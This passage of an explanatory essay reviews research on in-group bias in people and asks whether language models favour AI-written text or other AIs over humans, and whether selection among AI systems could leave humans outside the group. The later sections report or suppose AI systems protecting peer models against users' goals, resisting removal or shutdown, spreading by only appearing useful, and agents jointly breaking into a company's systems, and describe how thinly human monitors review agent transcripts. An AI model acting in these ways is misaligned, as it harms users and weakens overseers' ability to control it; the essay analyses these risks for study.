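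Outside football, Mousa found no clear change. She gave every player an $8 voucher for a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul, a 40-minute drive away, and invited them to a dinner with Muslim players and their families. Christians from mixed teams were not detectably more likely to use the voucher or attend the dinner. They were also no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours, and no less inclined to blame Muslim civilians for what Christians had suffered.

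The players may have come to trust particular Muslims without changing their minds about Muslims in general. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because a trip to Mosul takes more time, fuel and courage than voting for a sportsmanship prize. The design also made success more likely, because the Muslim players had fled ISIS too and made up only about a quarter of each squad.

### Does contact usually work?

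A 2006 review by Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp covered 515 studies and concluded that contact between groups reduces prejudice, but only 5% of those studies were experiments. In the rest, tolerant people may simply have sought out more contact.

Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, found 27 experiments that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day later. Contact reduced prejudice in 24 of the 27 comparisons they could analyse, by an average of 0.39 standard deviations. For prejudice against racial, ethnic and religious groups and immigrants, the average was 0.25. If prejudice follows a bell curve, this means a random person who has had such contact is less prejudiced than a random person who hasn't about 57% of the time.

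Even this estimate may be too high. Larger experiments found smaller effects, as would happen if small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. The three experiments whose researchers committed to an analysis in advance found an average effect of only 0.016. No experiment on racial or ethnic contact included anyone over 25, and none varied Allport's conditions to see which matter.

In one of those three, in northern Nigeria, Alexandra Scacco and Shana Warren put young Christian and Muslim men into 16 weeks of computer classes, some mixed and some single-religion. Prejudice didn't change, but men in the mixed classes discriminated less than men in the single-religion ones. As Paluck and colleagues report, this was because men in the single-religion classes had begun to discriminate more than people who took no class, so the mixed classes may have prevented harm that separation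 caused.

Later reviews have not settled whether contact reduces prejudice. The CGO's *Contact Interventions are Effective at Reducing Prejudice* concludes from 37 experimental papers that it does. *Can contact between groups reduce prejudice?* describes a 2021 review of 418 experiments on reducing prejudice, by contact and other means, which found troubling signs of publication bias. Contact probably reduces prejudice a little on average, and more towards the people someone actually meets.

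### A larger "we"

The psychologists Samuel Gaertner and John Dovidio proposed a different remedy, which is to persuade members of two groups that they belong to one larger group. People should then extend to former outsiders the favouritism they already show insiders. In 1989 they and two colleagues brought together pairs of three-person laboratory groups. Some participants came to see all six people as one group, and others as separate individuals. Bias fell in both cases, because those who saw one group liked the former outsiders more and those who saw individuals liked their former insiders less.

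A larger group still has outsiders. In a 2005 experiment by Mark Levine and colleagues, Manchester United supporters saw a runner fall and hurt himself. Supporters who had just been thinking about their love of football in general helped a man in a Liverpool shirt about as often as one in a United shirt, but were much less likely to help a man in a plain shirt.

Minorities may also have good reason to distrust a shared identity, since the majority usually defines it. Gaertner and Dovidio came to recommend that people keep their old identity within the new one. For example, someone might feel both Kurdish and Iraqi.

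In Mousa's leagues, playing with Muslims raised Christians' scores on a measure of national unity by 0.43 standard deviations, mainly because they agreed more that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary. Yet they were no more willing to live beside Muslims. People can evidently accept a common identity in principle long before it affects whom they want as neighbors.

### Can argument widen the circle?

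The philosopher Peter Singer thinks that reasoning itself pushes concern outward. His argument in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution gave people concern for their relatives, for those who return favours, and to some extent for their group.
2. It also gave them the ability to reason, which is useful for many other things.
3. A person who defends his conduct to his group can't just say that it benefits him. He has to offer reasons that others could accept, and so to treat his own interests as no more important than theirs.
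4. "It benefits us" is no better as a reason to give an outsider than "it benefits me" is to a neighbour.
5. A consistent reasoner will therefore extend equal concern to all people, and to animals that can suffer.

The fourth step of Singer's argument is the weakest. People have to justify themselves to their neighbours because they live with them, but they can often ignore foreigners. Singer has to assume that people care about consistency even when nobody can demand it of them. The Iraqi result also suggests that people can accept a conclusion without acting on it, though a two-month football programme is a poor test of an argument about centuries of moral debate.

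Other philosophers believe that evolution sets a firm limit. *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* argues that morality evolved to maximise cooperation in small groups, which leaves people badly equipped to deal with threats to everyone. It concludes that humanity urgently needs to improve its moral psychology by biological means. Besides its claim about morality's origins, the argument has to assume that people can't extend a capacity far beyond its original use, and that education and institutions can't make up the difference.

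Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell reject the first of these assumptions. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* they point to moral changes that small-group cooperation doesn't explain. Many countries spend money supporting severely disabled people and enforcing laws against animal cruelty, although animals and some of those people can't return the favour or take revenge. Human rights law protects people whatever group they belong to. Early groups that showed such restraint towards animals or rivals would probably have lost out.

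Buchanan and Powell explain this by analogy with the water flea. Some species grow spines and a helmet, but only if they detect chemical traces of predators while developing, because armour slows them down and uses energy. They argue that hostility to outsiders is a similar defence. It protects a group from attack, exploitation and disease, but deprives it of trade, marriages and alliances. Since early people met both dangerous and useful strangers, selection would have favoured those who could adjust their hostility to the situation. The peaceful state in Choi and Bowles's simulation shows how large the gains from tolerance can be when neighbours are tolerant too.

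On this view, inclusive morality is a luxury that spreads only where people are safe. It can shrink again if danger returns, or if people only believe it has. Buchanan and Powell therefore worry about leaders who gain from spreading false alarms. Some critics reply that this concedes the main point, because if concern for outsiders collapses under threat, it fails when outsiders most need it.

### What do the experiments favour?

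The experiments are evidence against the idea that people inherit a fixed list of outsiders. Students sorted people less by race within four minutes, and Christians who had recently fled for their lives chose to keep training with Muslims. But the experiments don't refute the firm-limit view, because a football team is a small cooperating group, and its members could start treating Muslims as insiders without caring about more people overall. The 42-country study is better evidence against a firm limit, because people in it gave money to anonymous foreigners who could not repay them later.

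Any account based only on alliances has trouble explaining concern for animals, since a hen can't take sides. Singer's argument explains this concern more easily. Buchanan and Powell's account is also compatible with it, because they claim only that safety makes such concern possible, not that safety produces it.

The evidence on threat is suggestive. Fear and competition made people care less about outsiders in the experiments on empathy, but telling them that a rival team was no longer a threat did not restore their empathy. This result does not necessarily contradict *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* (Buchanan and Powell, 2016), which is concerned with threats that people detect while growing up. A proper test of that paper's account would follow children from safe and dangerous places into adulthood.

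Buchanan and Powell also concede that favouritism towards insiders probably varies less than hostility towards outsiders. This fits the 42-country study, in which favouritism towards compatriots was no weaker under effective governments. Safety may do more to stop people harming outsiders than to make people treat them as insiders.

Where people draw the boundary is therefore much easier to change than whether they draw one. Team partly replaced race in how people grouped basketball players, and football fans came to treat Liverpool supporters as insiders, but not a man in a plain shirt. People don't form groups around every difference they can see, though. In Pietraszewski's version without teams, the men wore two colours of shirt and the students took almost no notice. Nor does drawing a boundary always lead to favouritism, since many of the people Böhm and colleagues studied were equally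 generous to insiders and outsiders.

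## Do present AI models favour other AIs over humans?

People easily change whom they count as part of their own group. Large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting the next word in huge amounts of human writing. They could easily pick up the human habit of favouring insiders, but they would not necessarily treat other AIs as insiders.

Suppose an employer uses a model to screen job applications, and it rejects a woman who wrote hers without AI help. The model may have learned a prejudice from human writing, such as one against people from her country. It may choose AI-written text more often, in which case she could have improved her chances by having a chatbot rewrite her application. Or it may favour AIs as a group, in which case it would choose an AI over her even if their applications were identical.

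There is good evidence that present AI models copy human prejudice, and fairly good evidence that they choose AI-written text more often than people do. Only favouring AIs as a group would make AIs the in-group and humans the out-group. There is very little evidence that models do this, and the most direct experiment is evidence against it.

### "We are" and "They are"

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 sentences beginning with "We are" and 1,000 beginning with "They are" from each of 77 models. Another program then classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

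With 56 of the models, the researchers could enter just "We are" or "They are" and let the model continue. Across these models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher after "They are". For example, if 30% of a model's "They are" sentences were positive, odds 93% higher would mean that about 45% of its "We are" sentences were positive.

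Human writing shows the same pattern. In web pages of the kind developers use to train models, sentences beginning "We are" had 68% higher odds of being positive than those beginning "They are", which had 70% higher odds of being negative. On each measure, at least three-quarters of the 56 models did not differ significantly from the human average.

Some of the difference may come from when people write "we" rather than from prejudice. Companies fill their websites with sentences like "We are proud to serve you", and few people publish sentences like "We are hopeless".

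It also matters who "we" refers to in a model's output. GPT-2, an early model, described "us" as talented young people on their way up. A person might write this about a group of people, not about AIs. If models copy the human "we", they copy an in-group made up of humans.

Hu and colleagues also changed whom "they" referred to by training several older models further on tweets by American Republicans or Democrats. After the Republican tweets, a small version of GPT-2 wrote, "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America." After the Democratic tweets, the same model described "them" as being as despicable as Trump supporters. Which side the model disparaged depended on who had written the tweets.

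The further training greatly increased the bias. Before it, the odds of a positive sentence were 86% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 83% higher after "They are". Afterwards, the figures were 361% and 550%. But when the researchers removed positive sentences about "us" and negative sentences about "them" from the tweets before training, the smallest GPT-2 model ended up about as biased as it had been at the start, or less.

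Most people use chatbots that developers have trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Hu and colleagues found less bias in these models, but still some. In records of real conversations, the models also showed less bias than the users did. The odds of a negative sentence were 57% higher after "They are" than after "We are" when a model was writing, and 158% higher when a user was.

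### Do models choose what other models have written?

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether models favour things described by an AI. They gave a model two descriptions of the same thing, one by a person and one by an AI, and asked which item it would recommend. They did not tell the model who had written each description.

The study used 109 products from a shopping website, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For each product, GPT-4 reduced the human advertisement to a list of features, and a model then wrote a new advertisement from the list. For each paper, a model read everything except the abstract and wrote a new abstract of about the same length. For each film, a model wrote a plot summary from only the title and the year.

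A model might choose AI-written descriptions simply because they are better. To check this, Laurito and colleagues also asked 13 research assistants to choose, without telling them who had written the descriptions. They argued that if people chose the AI's version less often than models did, quality could not fully explain the models' choices. The table shows how often the models and the people chose the item that an AI had described.

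| | Written by GPT-4: people | Written by GPT-4: models | Written by GPT-3.5: people | Written by GPT-3.5: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The gap is very large for products, moderate for papers, and absent for films that GPT-3.5 described. People also tended to choose GPT-4's descriptions of papers and films over the human ones, so some of the models' preference for those descriptions is probably because they were better written.

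These figures may understate the preference of some models, because many also tend to choose whichever item comes first. GPT-4 chose the first film 73% of the time. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so this tendency doesn't favour either author, but it can still hide a preference. Suppose a model chooses the first item 80% of the time regardless of author, and chooses the AI's version in 90% of the remaining cases. It will choose the AI's version in only 58% of all cases (40% + 18%).

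The comparison with people is weaker. Only six of the assistants judged each kind of item, and Laurito and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary. We also can't tell from the assistants' choices who was biased. They chose GPT-4's advertisements only 36% of the time, perhaps because the advertisements were worse, or because people like advertisements that sound human. For films, the two summaries may have differed in content as well as style, since the AI worked from the title and the person presumably knew the plot.

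Still, quality alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of 53 percentage points for products. Models probably respond to something in the style of AI-written text. Laurito and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a familiar style makes the product seem better. They also suggest that models may rate text lower when it shows signs of the author's class, race or nationality, which human writing does more often. In that case, some of the apparent preference for AI would be human prejudice that the models had copied.

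### Résumés that differ in one paragraph

The models in that experiment date from 2023 and 2024. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested slightly newer ones, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and controlled the content more tightly. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. Each began with a short summary of the applicant's experience. A model read the rest of the résumé, wrote a new summary, and then chose between its own summary and the applicant's.

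Xu and colleagues measure bias as the difference between how often a model selects its own text and how often it selects the alternative. After adjusting for quality, they found a bias of 67% to 82% across the major models. This means that when a model has to choose between its own summary and an equally good alternative, it chooses its own about 84% of the time at the low end of that range and about 91% at the high end.

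The adjustment for quality matters a great deal here because a fair recruiter might well choose the AI's version over a very short human summary. Half of the applicants' summaries were 50 words or shorter, and the shortest had three words. The researchers asked the models for 32 to 84 words.

The researchers adjusted for quality using a statistical model that took account of length, vocabulary, tone and similar features. They also asked 18 people to judge pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. This let the researchers check whether an AI model recognised a better summary equally often whoever had written it. Both methods leave room for doubt, because a count of long words or pronouns doesn't measure how convincing a summary is, and only three people judged each combination of authors.

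Xu and colleagues also had models choose between their own summaries and those of other models. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own, with a bias of 69% against Llama 3.3 and 28% against GPT-4o, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed no consistent preference for theirs. GPT-4o's strong bias against human summaries therefore can't be only a preference for its own writing, and must come from something that AI-written summaries have in common, whether style or a kind of quality that the adjustments missed.

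One proposed cause is that models recognise their own writing. According to Xu and colleagues, Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. To counter this, Xu and colleagues told the model to ignore where a résumé came from and look only at its content, and had it vote together with smaller models that are worse at recognising their own text. These measures reduced the bias against human summaries by 17% to 63%.

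That is useful to employers, but it doesn't prove that recognition causes the bias. An instruction to look only at the content might make a model less sensitive to style even if it couldn't identify who wrote the text. Adding other voters would dilute one model's bias whatever its cause.

The practical effect could be large. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. If an applicant with a human-written résumé had a 20% chance, one who used the employer's model would have a 25% to 32% chance. The difference was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

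But the applicants who gain in this simulation are human. An applicant can get the advantage by having a chatbot rewrite her résumé, which would be impossible if the model were judging whether she is human. Laurito and colleagues describe the likely result as a tax on people, who would have to pay for access to a good model to avoid being passed over. They also imagine a future in which AI agents do business for themselves and ordinary people can't use the best models. A preference for AI-written text would then disadvantage humans as a group, even if no model had any attitude towards humans.

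Newer models may still favour AI-written text. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, larger models showed particularly strong bias. But newer models also tend to write better, so in future experiments it will be harder to separate this bias from a sound judgement of quality.

### Sixty-four agents in two groups

To test whether models favour AIs as a group, researchers have to tell them who belongs to which group. One experiment came close to this by giving a version of Tajfel's minimal-group task to 64 language-model agents, which are models set up to make a series of decisions, often with a memory of earlier ones. The agents all ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and each played a pupil at a boarding school.

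In one version, the researchers divided the agents at random into two groups. Each agent then divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. No agent could give points to itself. In one table, column 7 gave both recipients 12 points, column 4 gave the insider 15 and the outsider 9, and column 1 gave the insider 18 and the outsider 6. In another version, all 64 agents belonged to one group, and the researchers told them that everyone in the other group was human.

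The three kinds of table differed in how much an outsider lost when an insider gained a point. Each result below is the average column number that agents chose, so a result well below 7 means they favoured the insider.

| Outsider's loss per point gained by the insider | Insider and outsider, both agents | Two insiders | Two outsiders | Insider and human outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 points | 4.67 | 6.78 | 6.72 | 6.73 |
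| 1 point | 4.17 | 6.84 | 6.88 | 6.72 |
| About half a point | 2.84 | 6.78 | 6.47 | 6.95 |

When both groups consisted of agents, the agents favoured their own group. They chose columns near the middle of the table when both recipients belonged to the same group, so the favouritism was not merely a preference for one side of the table. It also remained when the researchers swapped the rows of one table.

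The agents' behaviour looks more like favouritism than hostility. They moved furthest from the middle when this took the least from the outsider. An agent that wanted to hurt outsiders would have found the first table most attractive, because there each point for the insider took about two from the outsider. In the formula from the first section, favouring the insider in that table is worthwhile only if γ, the weight on outsiders, is less than half of α, the weight on insiders. In the last table, it is worthwhile even if γ is almost twice α.

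When the outsiders were human, the agents stopped favouring their own group and treated both sides equally. This is much milder than the danger the researchers set out to examine, that agents would treat other AIs as insiders and humans as outsiders. The agents could have done so here, because the group boundary also separated agents from humans.

The researchers think that the word "human" brings out habits of fair treatment that the model learned in training. This is plausible, because developers train chatbots to be helpful and polite to their users. The difference between the two versions also grew over repeated decisions, as agents facing other agents increasingly favoured their own group, while those facing humans came to treat everyone alike.

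Even the agents' favouritism towards their own group may have little to do with their being AIs. One agent explained that it wanted to reward "my classmate in Group A", as a schoolboy in Tajfel's experiment might have. Psychology textbooks describe that experiment in detail, so the model may have learned how people usually behave in such a story and continued it accordingly. If so, this result is another case of a model copying people, like the "We are" sentences.

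The experiment used only one small model and imaginary points, and the researchers say they don't know whether the results would carry over to real uses. A model that treats humans fairly in a short exercise might not do so when fairness conflicts with a goal someone has given it.

### Two teams of three

The agents that divided points gave up nothing by favouring insiders, so their choices could not be altruistic. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) used a game in which agents must give something up to help others. They tested whether Efferson and colleagues' theory, that repeated interactions and competition between groups together sustain cooperation, also holds for AI agents.

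Six agents, all running on the same small model, played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. If both cooperated, each got 3 points, and if neither did, each got 1. If only one cooperated, that agent got nothing and the other got 5. The instructions called the choices "action a" and "action b", so that the word "cooperate" would not influence the agents.

The researchers ran three kinds of tournament, five times each for every model:

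- With repeated dealings alone, there were no teams. Every agent played every other, with the goal of getting the highest personal score.
- With group competition alone, there were two teams of three. Agents played only against the other team, with the goal of getting the highest team score.
- In the combined version, there were again two teams of three, but agents played both teammates and rivals. Their goal was to get the highest team score and the highest personal score.

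The table shows how often agents cooperated.

| Model | Repeated dealings | Group competition | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

In two of the three models, agents cooperated most in the combined version, and mainly with their teammates. This looks like what the theory predicts, and Tonini and Galke compare it with the results from Papua New Guinea, where people were more generous to their own group than to outsiders.

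But the agents may have favoured their teammates only because the researchers had told them to raise their team's score, and not out of loyalty. Two teammates earn 6 points between them if both cooperate, 5 if only one does, and 2 if neither does, so an agent raises its team's score by cooperating with a teammate, whatever the teammate does. Cooperating with a rival lowers the team's score.

The design also can't separate the effect of competition from that of adding a team goal. Agents in the first tournament had only a personal goal, while those in the combined version also had a team goal. A fairer test would give a single team with no rivals the goal of raising its total. If its members cooperated as much as agents in the combined version, competition would have added nothing. The tournament with only group competition is an even less suitable comparison, because its agents never met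 a teammate and could cooperate only with rivals.

Agents running on the same two models also cooperated more with unknown partners in the combined version. In the first round of each match, agents weren't told their partner's identity or team. Qwen3 agents cooperated in 39% of these rounds, compared with 27% in the version with only repeated dealings. Phi-4 agents cooperated in 43%, compared with 29%. But two of an agent's five possible partners were teammates, so cooperating with an unknown partner could sometimes help the agent's own team. The samples were small, and the margins of error overlap.

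Cogito did not follow the pattern. Tonini and Galke suggest that it understood the game less well, since it gave worse answers to questions about the rules and its opponents. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

We can learn even less about evolution from the experiment. In Efferson and colleagues' theory, cooperative strategies spread because groups that have them replace groups that don't. In these tournaments, no agent had offspring, no losing team disappeared, and the models never changed. The results show how some models respond when someone puts them in a team.

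### What would show that a model favours AIs?

A model could also favour other AIs by protecting them. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that every model it tested acted to protect another model, without being asked and against the goals users had set. This is closer to loyalty than a preference for AI-written advertisements is, but it doesn't by itself show that the models favour AIs over humans, because they might do as much or more for a person in the same position.

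Cooperation between AIs can be similarly misleading. Agents with the same goal may work together because each needs the others to reach it, even if they don't care about each other.

The most direct test would keep the text the same and change only the label. Researchers could show a model two applications, one by a person and one by an AI, and sometimes swap the authors' names. A model that prefers the AI's style would keep choosing the AI's text even when it carried a human's name. A model that favours AIs as a group would choose whichever text carried an AI's name.

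Such a test should also include applicants whose identity is unknown, as Romano and colleagues did in their study of 42 countries. If a model treated AIs better than unknown applicants but treated humans and unknown applicants the same, it would be favouring AIs without penalising humans. Some labels should be arbitrary, such as "Group A" and "Group B", to show whether the model favours AIs in particular or any group it is put in.

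Economic games could use the same labels. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) describes an experiment in which 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against either a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 or another person. It studies the people's behaviour, but researchers could instead have the model play against partners labelled as human or AI. To test whether any favouritism towards AIs was also altruistic, they would have to design the game so that the model could help an AI only by giving up some of its own points.

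## Would selection among AI systems leave humans outside the group?

Experiments with current models don't show how their successors would behave after many rounds of competition. In Choi and Bowles's simulation, contests between groups can turn most of a population into parochial altruists. If AI systems went through similar contests, they might come to help each other and leave humans out, even if nobody designed them to.

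The argument for expecting this needs six premises:

1. AI systems differ from each other, and the more successful ones leave more copies.
2. Groups of AI systems whose members help each other outcompete groups whose members don't.
3. This competition produces lasting dispositions to help, as it may have produced loyalty and empathy in humans.
4. AI systems with these dispositions rely on some cue to tell who belongs to their group.
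5. Humans lack the cue.
6. AI systems lose little by leaving humans out.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) defends versions of most of these premises, though he doesn't arrange them this way. He argues that the forces that made humans kind to each other could make AIs kind to each other, but that humans would not benefit because they would have too little in common with AIs and too little to offer them.

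### Who decides which AI systems spread?

Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds leave more copies than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions, and that nobody has to want the result. Suppose a company runs two AI systems. It can switch off the first in a minute, but switching off the second would stop the business because that system handles so much daily work. If the company has to cut back, it will drop the first. Systems that are hard to remove will therefore become more common, even if nobody built them to resist removal.

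*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in selection among AI agents. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6, spent 25 rounds doing arithmetic with five-digit numbers. They differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. The agents had no information about the payment rule, no feedback and no memory of earlier rounds.

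In one market, each wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent that writes 309 tokens, the average at the start, loses 209 units a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth. By the end, agents wrote 160 tokens on average, and their accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%. The rules didn't penalise accuracy, but models make more mistakes in arithmetic when they don't write out the steps. When the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy did not fall.

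This is good evidence that selection can act on AI agents and change a trait that nobody explicitly rewarded or penalized. But the prompts evolved while the model stayed the same, and the agents could not help or harm one another.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet the three conditions but deny that selfish AIs would follow. They compare AI development to domestication. Aggression often helps a wild animal leave offspring, but breeders decide which domesticated animals reproduce, and a dog that bites people may leave none. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw.

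Boudry and Friederich argue that competition between companies need not change this, because customers and regulators can demand safety. Airlines, for example, compete fiercely, and flying has become much safer. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has far more uses than aircraft and that its makers understand it less well. But plant breeders chose which plants to keep for centuries without understanding heredity.

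Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they began to copy themselves without human supervision. They compare such systems to farm animals that have gone feral. In Quillette's *Why AI is not about to go feral* (2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as much as in nature. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" from "ecosystem" scenarios in a paper whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. Breeders set the criteria and control reproduction, while in an ecosystem the environment selects.

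Domestication is a strong reply to the claim that competition must make AIs selfish, but a weaker one to the claim that AIs could become parochial altruists, because people breed some animals for that very trait. A good guard dog is devoted to its household and hostile to strangers. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention dogs bred to be vicious towards anyone but their guardian, and point out that an army could breed lethal AIs while fully controlling their reproduction.

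Breeders can also get traits they didn't choose, as the arithmetic experiment shows. Real customers would soon notice a calculator that was wrong 90% of the time, but they would be much slower to notice that a system that served them well was indifferent to everyone else.

### What if AIs help to choose their successors?

The comparison with domestication assumes that people keep doing the selecting. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured.

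The figure doesn't measure who chooses which models spread. People could still decide whether to release Claude's successor even if Claude wrote most of its code. Anthropic also measured its own work, using Slack messages and other internal records, and its figure may not be typical of other companies.

But people can examine only a small part of what AI agents do. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. One of the company's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a human. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint on the company's work. People who inspect so little of what AI systems do can still select among them, but they know less about what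 they are selecting.

Boudry and Friederich argue that even if AIs were in charge of their own development, they would plan it intelligently, so the selection would not be blind. That may be true, but whose interests the planning would serve is a separate question. Human breeders also had foresight, and they used it to breed chickens for people's benefit.

### What happens in groups made of copies?

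The second and third premises concern helping within groups, which the models of human evolution describe in detail. Applying those models to AI is an extrapolation, and some of their quantities have only rough counterparts in AI.

In the example of two groups of one hundred, altruism spread only if F_ST, the share of variation between groups, exceeded c/b, the helper's loss divided by the benefit. The median F_ST in Bowles's data on foragers was 0.075. At that level, an act in which the helper loses 1 unit has to bring more than 13 units of benefit for altruism to spread.

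If each group consists of copies of one model, and some models help their own copies while others don't, then all the variation is between groups and F_ST is 1. Helping then spreads whenever b exceeds c, so a benefit of 1.1 units is enough to outweigh a cost of 1. Helping can persist without war because the helpers' groups contain no selfish members to take advantage of them.

Copies of one model can still differ in their instructions, as the agents doing arithmetic did. If successful prompts spread too, F_ST will be below 1. But selection can quickly make a group more uniform. In eight of the ten runs in which Pilgrim and colleagues charged for tokens, all the final agents descended from a single founder.

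The groups must also be able to grow at different rates. If each developer's computers could run only a fixed number of copies, being helpful would not let a model spread. Choi and Bowles's foragers face this problem, so their groups can spread only by taking over other groups' places. A successful AI model, by contrast, earns money that can pay for more computers. When customers switch models, a data centre can also run the winner's copies in place of the loser's, much as the winning foragers' children settle the losers' land, but without any fighting.

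Copying models between developers acts like migration between groups. Suppose one company uses only a model whose copies help each other, and another uses only a model whose copies don't. If each company then gives 30% of its work to the other's model, helpers make up 70% of the first group and 30% of the second, and F_ST falls from 1 to 0.16. In the earlier example, where b was 5 and c was 1, helping would then decline. Merging two models, or training one on another's output, could also make groups more alike.

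Such borrowing is common. Boudry and Friederich argue that as developers share innovations, lines of descent mix and natural selection weakens. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares the process to bacteria picking up antibiotic resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. The comparison with migration is imperfect, though, because migrants in the human models move at random, whereas developers copy what works. If helpfulness makes teams of AIs more successful, rival developers may copy it, and it could spread without any group replacing another.

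The second premise also requires helpfulness to affect which groups win. Bowles had no measurement of this effect for foragers, and it would be hard to measure for AI too. Customers may choose a model because it is cheap, fast or already part of their office software. Teams of agents may work well because a program assigns their tasks, even if no agent has any tendency to help.

The third premise is harder to defend. People may have needed loyalty and guilt because nobody could program them to cooperate, whereas a developer can instruct its agents to share their results today and cancel the instruction tomorrow. And if a copy gives up its turn on a computer to another copy of the same model, it may not be sacrificing anything that matters to selection, because the developer reproduces the model rather than that copy. The copy could therefore cooperate without feeling loyal, as a skin cell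 does in serving the body.

A lasting disposition could still be useful when instructions don't cover a situation, such as in an unforeseen emergency. Hendrycks also notes that helping can become a habit that requires no calculation. Selection would probably favour such habits in some settings and central control in others, and only the habits resemble moral emotions.

Large groups of AI agents can act together. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a test at OpenAI that involved about 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents cooperated against an outsider, but this doesn't show that selection had made them loyal. They may have worked together because they had the same task.

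### Where would the boundary fall?

Hendrycks defends the fifth premise by appealing to kinship. AIs will be much more like each other than like us, he argues, so kin selection would make them favour each other. He points out that we are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and that we would not want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. (He states the rule for kin selection backwards, but his conclusion does not depend on the slip.)

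But in this theory, individuals are related if they share a disposition to help more often than they would by chance, not if they are merely alike. Traits that all AI systems have therefore can't make any of them more closely related to each other. In Hendrycks's own example of selfishness, male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, even though the cubs belong to the same species.

Some groups also don't need a cue, although the fourth premise assumes they all do. An agent that only ever meets copies of itself can help everyone it meets. A cue matters when agents from several groups mix, and it could be a password, a digital signature or a style of writing. People rely heavily on signs of who is allied with whom, and a useful cue for AIs would likewise show who shares in the group's success. Which groups compete will therefore matter more than which individuals are AIs.

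| Competing groups | Traits that selection favours | Position of humans |
|---|---|---|
| All AIs against all humans | Taking help from other AIs and giving little | Outsiders |
| One developer's models against another's | Helping copies of the same model, refusing to help rivals | Customers and suppliers of both |
| Mixed teams of people and AIs against other mixed teams | Helping any teammate who improves the team's chances | Insiders to one team, outsiders to the other |

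The first case, in which all AIs form a single group, is the most frightening, but selection between groups is least likely to produce it because there would be no other groups of AIs to outcompete. Within the group, a model that accepted help from every other AI but used its own resources only to copy itself would outgrow the models that helped others. AIs could still form an alliance against humans if they shared an interest, such as avoiding shutdown. Selection for helping AIs in general would not explain such an alliance, which could break up when their interests diverged.

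In the second case, selection favours models that help their own copies. Whether it also favours sabotage depends partly on the number of rivals. If there are two developers, the one that harms its rival may win all the rival's customers. If there are ten of equal size, each of the eight bystanders gains as much as the saboteur, which bears the whole burden. Human customers help decide who wins, so selection also favours models that please them. Hendrycks warns that a model can spread just as well by only appearing useful.

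The third case already exists in companies and armies. Selection here favours AIs that help their human teammates, but only while those people improve the team's chances. Suppose the people in a team add 30 units to its output and take 20 to support, so the team would lose 10 units by dropping them. If better AIs reduce the people's contribution to 15, the team would gain 5 units without them. Hendrycks expects this to happen eventually. He thinks groups of AIs alone will outcompete mixed groups unless humans add value, just as a jury of adults judges better than a jury of adults and toddlers.

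Until then, mixed teams are the closest counterpart to Choi and Bowles's warriors. An AI that helped its own soldiers and attacked the enemy's would treat some humans as insiders and others as outsiders. An army might deliberately select for AIs that behave this way.

### Would humans face hostility or neglect?

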